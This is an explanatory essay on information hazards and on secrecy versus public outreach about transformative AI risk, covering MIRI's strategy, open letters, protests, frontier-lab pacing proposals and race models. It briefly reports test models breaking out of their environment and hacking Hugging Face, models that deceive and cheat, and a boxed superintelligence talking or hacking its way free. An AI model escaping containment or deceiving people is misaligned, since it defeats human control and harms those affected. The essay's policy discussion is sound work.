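# Secrecy and Public Outreach on the Risks of Transformative AI

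## What is being decided when someone chooses whom to tell about AI risk?

Many researchers, funders and campaigners think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about how widely to say so. Some would say little, because they fear that talk of very powerful AI attracts people who want to build it. Some prefer selective engagement, which means informing or persuading chosen groups, such as researchers, company leaders or officials, without a public campaign. Others argue for public outreach through media, books, campaigns or protest. A person who decides to speak also decides what to say, to whom, when and in how much detail, and changing any of these can make a helpful disclosure harmful. The common shorthand for the dispute, "secrecy or openness", leaves out most of these decisions.

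### Transformative AI and existential risk

The debate concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Its *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes three developments, any one of which would probably qualify. First, AI systems could do, without human help, all the scientific work behind a technology that goes on to cause such a transition. Second, they could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its total wages, at about the cost of human labour. Third, a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main driver of the change. None of these requires a machine that has feelings or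 matches people at everything, so transformative AI is a broader term than "artificial general intelligence", a machine able to do any intellectual task that a human can, and "superintelligence", an intellect far beyond human ability in virtually every field.

Readers tended to underestimate the size of the change that Open Philanthropy had in mind. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser blamed this partly on loose use of the phrase "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the first industrial revolution was larger than those associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. The comparison is still vague, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is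 far from obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI to bring about change on that scale. This vagueness makes it harder to warn people, because a listener may hear "transformative" and picture only better office software.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Transformative AI need not pose such a risk, since its definition covers enormous benefits as well as disasters. *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2011), describes one way it could. A superintelligent program that could communicate only by text might hack its way out of confinement, or persuade its human keepers to release it, and then use people or machines to act in the physical world.

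### When true information does harm

Bostrom's paper is mainly about information hazards, which he defines as risks of harm that come from spreading true information. He lists several dozen types, three of which bear on AI.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, while an idea hazard needs only a general idea. The idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction, for example, may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs to work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to an idea that is already available leads someone else to act on it. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme. Biological weapons were already a familiar idea, but American alarm marked them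 out as worth pursuing.

People often stretch the term "information hazard." Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?*, an explainer from a research group concerned with existential risk, points out that a hazard is a risk and may never turn into harm. A paper on a technology that looks dangerous creates an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. The person who learns the information may not be the one harmed, and in the most important cases the harm falls on many others. Calling information hazardous also does not mean that people should keep it to themselves, because the benefits of sharing it may outweigh the risk. Bostrom does not try to measure how common or serious these harms are. He thinks the best response in many cases is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, since ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge.

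### Five kinds of information

"Telling people about AI risk" can mean sharing any of five things, and people who argue about it misunderstand each other when they have different ones in mind.

One thing a person might share is the argument that AI could be catastrophic. It is general reasoning about what very capable systems might do and why people might fail to control them, and it contains almost nothing that would help an engineer build one. Any danger in sharing it is an attention hazard, because a listener may remember how powerful AI could be but forget the warning.

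The claim that powerful AI is possible or near is separate from the claim that it is dangerous. Karnofsky made the first kind of claim in 2016 when he put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. Someone who accepts such a forecast but doesn't believe that AI is dangerous may simply want to build it first. A warning about AI, however, carries little urgency unless the listener also accepts that such AI could arrive. Bostrom observes that merely demonstrating that something can be done makes it more likely that someone else will try to do it. Much of the case for silence rests on the concern that warning people about powerful AI will also encourage some of them to build it.

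Technical ideas that could help build powerful AI include training methods, source code and chip designs. These are classic idea and data hazards, and recipients can use them whatever their views on the risk. Facts about particular systems include test results, failures, accidents and cases of misuse. A report may give only the finding ("this model helped testers break into a network") or enough of the method for a reader to repeat it. The third kind of information is the plans of people trying to reduce the risk, such as which law they will press for, what compromise they would accept and which companies they hope to win over. Disclosing a plan lets outsiders correct its flaws but also helps opponents prepare for it.

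Other writers classify the information differently. A post from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, divides information about AI development into technical and strategic rather than placing it all on a single scale from open to secret. Technical information includes research papers, data and code, while strategic information includes goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards. According to the post, Bostrom thinks openness about strategic information is probably beneficial in both the short and the long run. That broad conclusion covers a company's stated goals as well as forecasts that powerful AI is imminent, which are what advocates of silence most fear spreading. Bostrom's own paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, considers source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately.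 He finds openness about safety measures and goals plausibly good for both people alive now and future generations, but does not extend that judgement to source code.

### Six audiences

The effect of sharing information depends on what the recipient can do with it. AI researchers choose which problems to work on. Company leaders control budgets and release dates, and those at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, can slow the work down or speed it up. Officials and legislators can compel a company to act or pay for a national programme. Rival governments can negotiate, copy or steal. The public votes, buys and protests, but mostly waits for others to act. Journalists decide what the other groups hear about.

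Two episodes from biology show how audiences can draw a lesson that the speaker never intended. According to Lewis and colleagues, when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons useful and began to develop them. In 2018, a team published its method for assembling horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from commercially bought DNA fragments. Specialists learned little about what was feasible, since others had already assembled far larger genomes. But Esvelt (2018) complains in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* that news articles then spelled out the principle and its possibilities for everybody else.

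The table pairs each of the five kinds of information with each of the six audiences. Each cell gives a possible good use, then a possible bad one after the semicolon, without any claim about how likely either is.

| Audience | Argument that AI could be catastrophic | Claim that powerful AI is possible or near | Technical ideas that could help build it | Facts about particular systems | Plans for reducing the risk |
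|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Take up safety work; write the subject off as the province of cranks | Start on safeguards earlier; switch to building it | Find the flaws; train stronger systems | Reproduce and fix a fault; copy a dangerous ability | Improve the plan; work around its limits |
| Company leaders | Delay a risky release; decide that only they should build it | Budget for safety; hurry to beat competitors | Adopt a safer design; gain ground on rivals | Look for the same fault at home; learn how far a rival has got | Agree on shared limits; lobby against them early |
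| Officials and legislators | Write rules; treat AI as a weapon to acquire | Prepare laws in time; fund a crash programme | Judge what needs control; hand the idea to the military | Order a repair or halt a release; bury an awkward result | Give the plan legal force; water it down |
| Rival states | Negotiate limits; see a route to dominance | Come to talks sooner; start a programme of their own | Make their systems safer; close the technical gap | Guard against a shared danger; exploit the weakness | Match the restraint; take advantage of it |
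| Journalists | Explain the reasoning; reduce it to science fiction | Check forecasts against evidence; feed the hype | Explain what is at stake; point out a use that others had missed | Expose a cover-up; publicise a method of misuse | Scrutinise the planners; make a scandal of a draft |
| The public | Demand protection; despair or stop listening | Plan work, schooling and votes; pour money into the industry | Very little; a few people gain the means of misuse | Avoid an unsafe product; imitate a misuse | Consent or object; lose trust if the plan looks manipulative |

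Whether to share information about AI depends on both what the information is and who would receive it. A researcher might find a way to halve the cost of training a very capable model. Publishing it where a rival state's engineers will read it would give them a cheaper route to powerful AI and improve safety only slightly at best. The same researcher might also know that a model already on sale helped testers break into computer networks. Telling a legislator would reveal a problem that the law could address and give the legislator hardly any new power to do damage. Secrecy therefore looks right for the training method and openness for the test result. But secrecy could be better for the test result too if it came with the testers' full method, because those instructions might leak from the legislator's office.

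Lewis and colleagues explain why the danger of a fact depends on who learns it. Only something as large as a state could use even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in a banking program. Their rule of thumb is that people can share easily discovered information widely when the likely wrongdoers are few and highly skilled, because those wrongdoers probably have it already. When they are many and unskilled, even an easy insight may give most of them a step they would never have managed alone.

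Both situations occur in AI. A leading laboratory will probably soon find the obvious next improvement to a training method on its own, while a petty criminal may never think of an obvious way to misuse a chatbot. The parallel with biology is incomplete, however, because most of the biological cases involve a malicious user, but much of the worry about transformative AI concerns well-meaning developers in a race. In such a race, developers or states give up safety for speed because they fear that a rival will build transformative AI first, and screening out bad actors does little to prevent this.

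### Telling, waiting and the cost of silence

Disclosure is hard to undo. Esvelt notes that it takes just one well-meaning scientist to release a technological hazard permanently. If ten people hold the same finding and nine keep quiet, the tenth can still disclose it and so decide for everyone. A person who has said nothing can still speak next month, perhaps with better advice. This is a reason to wait when the danger is unclear and a short delay would clarify it. Lewis and colleagues add that people should usually be cautious when they are uncertain about the size of a hazard, since underestimating it tends to do more harm than overestimating it.

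The option to speak later can lose its value, though. Another group may publish first, or the information may come too late. A warning about a faulty system, for example, helps much less after millions of people have started using it. Secrecy imposed late can also draw attention to the secret. When people argue publicly over whether scientists should have released a result, bad actors learn which result to look up. Bostrom recalls that *Spycatcher*, a book he describes as rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

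Secrecy also harms people, because they cannot act on what they do not know. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently failed to neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence on the ground that no antitoxin yet existed. This sharply limited how many laboratories could look for one. When other laboratories received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can make it harder to assess the risk that prompted it. An AI developer that keeps a worrying test result secret runs the same danger, since nobody outside can check whether the problem is real or whether other systems share it.

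An earlier case involved the same consideration. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to control mouse populations published a paper reporting that mousepox virus with an added gene killed vaccinated mice, which suggested that someone might modify smallpox in the same way. The Australian government had decided that publishing was safer, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do. Some experts credit the paper with prompting work on drugs against smallpox. Others thought it only endangered society. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe the accidents the paper prevented or the weapons programmes it may have encouraged.

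Silence about AI risk denies people a say in decisions that affect them, which is a loss even if it causes no accidents. Before Esvelt and his colleagues published the details of gene drive, a method of spreading an engineered change through a wild population, they consulted experts from several fields, who agreed that it would be difficult to misuse. Esvelt's team then argued that such research should be done in the open because people deserve a timely voice in decisions intended to affect them. Transformative AI would affect nearly everyone, so the same claim applies at least as strongly. Whoever keeps a secret also usually judges alone whether it is justified. Bostrom, who takes information hazards seriously, warns that policies of restriction have often served special interests and that secrecy encourages corruption.

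## Why did AI safety groups first avoid the public and later address it?

Until 2023, most people working on AI safety took their concerns to researchers, funders and a few company leaders, and made little effort to reach anyone else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American non-profit and one of the oldest groups in the field, then turned to governments and the public. By 2026, senior people at frontier developers were also publicly warning about the speed of their own work.

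### A community of researchers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality, which Yudkowsky later decided was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. MIRI (2024) says in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that it had mostly focused on alignment research and on outreach to technical people who might do such research themselves.

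Yudkowsky explained this choice in October 2013 to Karnofsky and two researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic). According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he had little hope of approaching an unfamiliar AI project thirty years later, just before disaster, and handing over results that would make its system safe. He thought the developers would need to have worried about safety from the start, far more than any AI project did at the time. He was therefore gathering people to do research rather than to influence others. Muehlhauser, then at MIRI, added that technical problems attracted more capable people and more interest from universities than strategic problems did.

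Steinhardt argued that the more technical work safety researchers complete, the later in a system's development someone can add safeguards. In his view, building them in from the start takes less technical work but much more outreach, presumably because someone has to persuade the developers before they begin. MIRI wanted safety built in from the start but was not trying to persuade most developers. Its plan depended on an unusually cautious project, at MIRI or elsewhere, building transformative AI first.

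### A conference without reporters

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI safety in San Juan, Puerto Rico. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers wanted candid discussion, so they kept the media out and promised that nobody would share a participant's talk or remarks without permission. They made the event public only after it ended, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The guests included the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI later that year. The risk of press coverage would have made it hard for people in such positions to speculate freely about dangerous machines.

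The secrecy covered only the discussion. Speakers' slides went online, and the institute soon published an open letter calling for research on making AI reliable and beneficial. The letter mentioned the dangers only mildly, but some news outlets presented it as an attempt to save humanity from machines. Bart Selman, a computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, said in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that one purpose had been to calm that kind of hysteria. He wanted to talk about nearer problems, such as a mortgage company's software accidentally breaking privacy law. He said superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written about little else.

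The magazine's writer blamed careless journalists, but then had to add that he had underplayed the institute's own interest in superintelligence. Musk was one of the celebrities whose warnings filled the coverage. He had just promised the institute $10 million to distribute as grants for the research proposed in the letter, on keeping AI beneficial.

Other AI researchers disliked the coverage too. On a conference panel later that year, Kambhampati complained in *Don't think of a killer robot* (2015) that much of the public debate was about "stopping evil AI" and that his field was mostly reacting to it. Safety groups had reason to care what such researchers thought, since the technical work depended on them. Each frightening headline risked making the subject look disreputable to them. Nevertheless, by October the organisers of the Puerto Rico conference wanted more public attention, according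 to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 a year in review*.

### The case for waiting

Two years later, Freitas-Groff (2017) reported in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* that most people in AI safety still thought only research was useful at that stage, and that even approaching elites was premature. The people he asked gave several reasons. Nobody yet knew how to make AI safe, so there was little to ask a government for. Regulation might restrain conscientious developers and leave the field to reckless ones. Most of the danger was also so far off that working on it was like working on climate change in 1900.

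Some people also feared that publicity would set off an arms race between governments, though others replied that it might equally lead them to cooperate.

Freitas-Groff accepted part of the case for waiting but doubted that winning over members of the public would do harm. He thought that confrontational outreach might polarise people, but that careful and friendly outreach need not. He also thought governments could act before anybody solved alignment, for example by getting the main developers to coordinate. Having nothing to ask for was a good reason to wait only if a campaign had to offer a technical solution. MIRI eventually asked for a halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI, which requires no such solution.

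In 2017 MIRI was still far from making that demand. It had just begun a new programme of alignment research, and in 2018 it decided to keep most of its results internal by default, as Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported.

### Three public warnings in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Later that month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including many prominent AI researchers, and this time the organisers wanted press coverage. Anthony Aguirre of the institute, who had attended the 2015 Puerto Rico conference and helped draft the new letter, recalls in Bloomberg Businessweek's *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question* that at the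 time of the conference there were no "giant companies competing with one another". A private understanding among researchers might have restrained AI development in 2015, but by 2023 it would also have had to restrain companies that were racing to sell products.

Yudkowsky thought the letter's proposal was too modest. In a TIME article that March, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, which governments would enforce through an international agreement. The article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week.

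In May, hundreds of AI scientists and public figures, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no policy, so people could sign it even if they disagreed about what to do. By contrast, a reader who accepted the argument in Yudkowsky's article also had to accept a drastic remedy.

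### What changed MIRI's mind

MIRI says three developments in 2023 persuaded it to put more effort into reaching policymakers and the people who influence them, including the general public. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. Policymakers and members of the public responded to arguments about extinction more receptively and sensibly than it had expected. More people were also taking the risk seriously, even within machine learning. MIRI credits this partly to the extinction statement and to public warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field. At a US Senate forum that year, the majority leader opened by asking attendees how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

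MIRI had already lost hope in its own research by December 2020, when Nate Soares, then its head, wrote that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. For the next two years MIRI looked for better plans, supported some smaller projects and wrote up its views, mostly for people already interested. Losing hope in technical work removed the main alternative to a political campaign, but it cannot by itself explain the turn to the public, because MIRI began campaigning only after the public had surprised it.

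More capable models contributed to the change by convincing some MIRI staff that there was less time. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers expected artificial general intelligence within ten years. Better models also made the subject easier to raise with outsiders. MIRI thinks ChatGPT helped widen the range of opinions about AI that people could voice without seeming absurd. Because better models were partly responsible for the public's receptiveness, it is hard to weigh the effects of the two against each other.

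This is also MIRI's own account of its reasons, and MIRI had little evidence about public opinion at the time. High traffic for a magazine article suggests curiosity but not necessarily agreement. Opinion polls measure agreement better, but MIRI's account relies on reactions to particular interviews, articles and meetings.

MIRI's pessimism about research was also disputed. One reader of the update argued that perhaps only ten or twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. If so, their failure was weak evidence that the problem was too hard to solve in time. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, also disagreed with the new priorities and wanted the institute to keep a substantial focus on research.

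### The campaign for a shutdown

In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI (2024) aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It did not expect this to happen soon, so it also asked, more modestly, that governments and laboratories prepare an "off-switch", meaning the international controls and procedures they would need if they later decided to stop.

MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff, since they could pass laws. Some of them lacked the background to judge its claims, so MIRI also wanted to reach their advisers, especially people with experience in national security. It needed to reach the general public because elected politicians want to please their constituents. MIRI still addressed technical people because they were its most convinced supporters and the only people who could hold its arguments to a high standard.

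Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and to protect its credibility by sounding less strange. MIRI gave three reasons for refusing. Many other organisations were already working through compromise, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. MIRI also thought that audiences had grown numb to ordinary political speech and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Most importantly, it thought that only the full argument could persuade people to support a demand as large as a worldwide shutdown.

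That last reason applies to few other groups. An organisation that only wants companies to test their models before release doesn't need to convince anybody that the alternative is extinction. Bluntness also carries risks. MIRI expected that some people might dismiss it or stop inviting it to meetings. A reader of its earlier update warned that if alignment research seemed to make progress over the next few years, MIRI could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. Someone at MIRI broadly agreed, saying that people should trust the group less if it turned out to be wrong. A critic of the communications strategy objected that MIRI rarely made predictions that anyone could check before a catastrophe, which would make such an error hard to discover.

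MIRI also listed outreach it did not plan to do. It would not organise protests or other grassroots campaigns because it did not think it would be good at them, although some of its staff joined protests as individuals. It would not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities because it thought others were better placed to do so, and that by the time anyone could demonstrate the abilities it feared most, it would be too late. It also did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous, since his time and energy were already limited and it hoped to find another spokesperson.

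The new audience was hard to write for. Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* describes a team that began the year with two people and then hired three more. Everyone at MIRI wanted a global halt, but they disagreed about whom they were addressing. Senior staff knew the many ways clever, technically minded people misread MIRI's arguments. The newer writers had taught difficult ideas to ordinary audiences and worried that technical arguments would lose those audiences. The two groups often doubted each other's drafts, and by the spring this had become a major obstacle to publishing. The team missed its target of launching a new website in 2024, and some members were disappointed by how little they had written for the public.

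MIRI had planned a short book for general readers, and in September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states MIRI's central claim. A month later the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The institute's 2023 letter had asked for a pause of at least six months. The new demand had no fixed end and gave the public a say in whether the work should resume.

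### From books to protests

Other campaigners organised protests, which MIRI had declined to do. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI borrowed methods from the climate movement in the two years to late 2025. PauseAI wants to halt development of the most powerful systems and forbids its members to break the law. Its protests were often very small. Holly Elmore, who runs its American branch, said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

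In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike to exert more pressure than a one-day demonstration could. Michael Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, had found an earlier PauseAI protest too brief and too easy to ignore. The hunger strikers put pressure directly on companies, whereas MIRI wanted voters to influence politicians.

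The protesters had concluded that working from the inside was too fragile or too friendly to industry. Safety advocates had welcomed an executive order on AI from President Trump's predecessor, but Trump had cancelled it. Technology investors and executives had also put more than $100 million into campaign groups supporting pro-AI candidates. Felix de Simone of PauseAI's American branch also thought some people in AI safety still trusted certain companies as the "good guys", although all of them were in the same race.

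Older worries about publicity returned as worries about a mass movement. The writer Anton Leicht argued that such a movement would push misguided proposals and make reasonable safety organisations look bad by association. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist now working in AI safety, feared that the more passionate opponents of AI would drown out people who understood the problem. Late in 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat by someone with links to Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Cathy Rogers, who studies social movements at the research group Social Change Lab, thought that many experts underrated the public's ability to follow complicated subjects. She accepted that violence could taint a whole movement, but pointed out that disruptive protest can also make room for moderates. When Insulate Britain blocked major roads, most people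 disliked its tactics, but more moderate home insulation groups then gained ground.

### Warnings from inside the companies

The founders of DeepMind discussed AI risk privately in 2015, but in 2026 some of the people building frontier models began to make their case publicly. In January Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, published a long essay criticising the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 but warning that real danger was considerably closer than in 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In June Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development.

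On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the systems. They argued that competition prevented any one company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of controlling the pace. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

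The signatories' view of competition helps explain why they spoke publicly. An employee worried about one careless project can raise it with a manager, but a manager who believes that rivals will carry on regardless has little reason to stop. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had moved to another laboratory, said the statement helped create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. People at each company could now see that people at the others shared their concern, and that the others knew this too, which private conversations within one company could not have achieved.

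The statement asked only for preparations, so that governments and companies could slow AI development later if they chose, as the blogger Zvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Many readers thought it asked for more. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that the employees had urged the government to slow development. Zvi thought that asking only for preparations had won signatures. The drafters had also avoided the words "pause" and "shutdown" and had not spelled out the full danger, so people could sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down or that extinction was likely. MIRI had decided that only the whole argument would produce strong enough action, while the drafters accepted a weaker demand so that powerful insiders would sign.

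The companies responded warmly in public. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quoted OpenAI as saying that the world might at some point need to control the rate of progress, and Anthropic also supported the idea. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same week that slowing down might be necessary to give society time to adapt.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should slow down now. One reason was that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, which he said had made progress drastically faster since about that summer. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, which had shown him what a large group of misaligned AI agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group might take over much of the internet and cause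 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposed a plan with three steps. First, each frontier developer would let independent evaluators work inside the company, with roughly an employee's access, to check whether it was keeping its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman promised to match it.

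More capable models made both MIRI and Amodei want to slow AI down, but MIRI had lost hope in alignment research, while Amodei believed it had become more promising and could still succeed if researchers had time. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, and that studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 could deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn a great deal from an extra year or two.

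Amodei also had a commercial interest in how people received the essay. Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers to list on the stock market, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted the tension between warning about a technology and raising money to build it. Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers dismissed the essay as marketing, while others thought that slowing down was nowhere near enough. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. Limits that also bound its rivals could benefit a leading company. But evaluators with inside access could embarrass Anthropic, and it had accepted them before anyone required it to. President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown, and a Chinese state newspaper described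 the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

That November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build transformative AI first and because he believed that developers could build AI safely. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* complained that Amodei asserted that developers could do this without arguing for it, and that a company racing ahead to set a good example also makes its rivals race. Amodei was now telling the public that careful companies could make the risks very small, while MIRI was saying that no company should be building such systems.

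## Does spreading the word about powerful AI speed up the race to build it?

The most serious argument for silence is that warning people that AI could decide the future of the world also tells them it would be worth owning. Listeners have to accept that AI might be extremely powerful before they can see why it might be catastrophic, and some will be persuaded only of its power. An investor may then decide to fund a laboratory, and an official may decide that their own country must have the technology first. A few rich or talented listeners can start a company, but slowing an industry down takes agreement from almost everyone in it, so outreach could add a competitor even if most of the audience reacts with caution.

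Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. Publicity might lead existing developers to cut corners once they learn how close their rivals are, and it might also draw in developers who would otherwise have done something else. Game theorists have mostly studied the first effect, and the history of the leading AI companies is relevant to the second.

### A race between two teams

The best-known model of such a race is in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, x, a random number between 0 and an upper limit, μ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes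 a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The limit μ sets how much skill matters. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so when μ is large, skill usually decides the race and a team gains little by doing so.

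The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The result depends on what the teams know.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team would have to cut its own safety level to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. These values are equal when s = Δ/e, which is therefore the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the second team to overtake. If Δ/e is more than 1, the leader can take every precaution.

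If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), where n is the number of teams and s is again capped at 1. For two teams this is x/(1 + e). Strong teams are more careful because they will probably win anyway, and cutting corners would make that win more dangerous.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, all choose the same level, μ/(en), again capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues thought this resembled the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what money and talent they had but not how hard the problem was.

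Suppose two teams, A and B, have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.6, with e = 0.5 and μ = 2, and both teams know this. A's lead of 0.6 is larger than e, so A takes every precaution and no disaster follows. B could win only by cutting its safety level below 0.4, which would be worth less than 0.4 to B, while a safe victory by A is worth 0.5 to B.

If B's capability rises to 1.1, A leads by only 0.1, so A's safety level falls to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If A kept every precaution, B could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.9, and B would much prefer that to losing.

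If each team had known only its own capability, A would have chosen a safety level of 1.2/1.5 = 0.8 against either rival, leaving a 20% chance of disaster. The table also gives the average risk over every possible pair of teams, calculated from the paper's formulas for total risk. For two teams and these values, the average is 1 − μ/(3e) + (μ − e)³/(3eμ²) when capabilities are public and (1 + e)²/(3μ²) when they are private.

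| What the teams know | Disaster risk, A at 1.2 and B at 0.6 | Disaster risk, A at 1.2 and B at 1.1 | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both capabilities | 0% | 80% | 23% |
| Only their own | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Public knowledge therefore makes an uneven race safer and a close one much more dangerous. On average it does slightly more harm than good here, because one close rival is enough to make a public race dangerous, while a private race is dangerous only when the winner, and therefore every team, is weak. As skill comes to matter more, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance of a close finish.

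The result can reverse even within this model. If μ is 1 rather than 2, so that shortcuts matter more, the average risk is 42% with public capabilities and 56% with private ones. Armstrong and colleagues noticed this exception, which appears when enmity and the importance of skill are both low. They also acknowledged that secrecy could make it harder for teams to build the trust needed for an agreement.

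In this example, adding a third team raises the average risk from 23% to 32% when capabilities are public, and from 19% to 25% when they are private. Making private capabilities public when there are two teams adds only about four percentage points. A warning that brings in one new competitor would therefore do more damage here than one that only reveals how the existing competitors stand. Economists have since questioned whether fewer competitors are always safer. According to UChicago Harris, a public policy school, a 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn suggests that the answer may depend as much on economics as on technology.

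### Adding luck

In *Racing to the precipice* the team with the highest score always wins, even if it leads by a hair. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the model to allow for it. Two states compete to build a powerful military technology. Each has a performance k, equal to its capability minus its safety level as before, but the better performer now wins only with some probability:

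P(A wins) = exp(m·k_A) / (exp(m·k_A) + exp(m·k_B))

The number m is the race's decisiveness. When m = 0, each state has an equal chance of winning, whatever the states do. As m grows, smaller leads are enough to decide the race, and at the extreme the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

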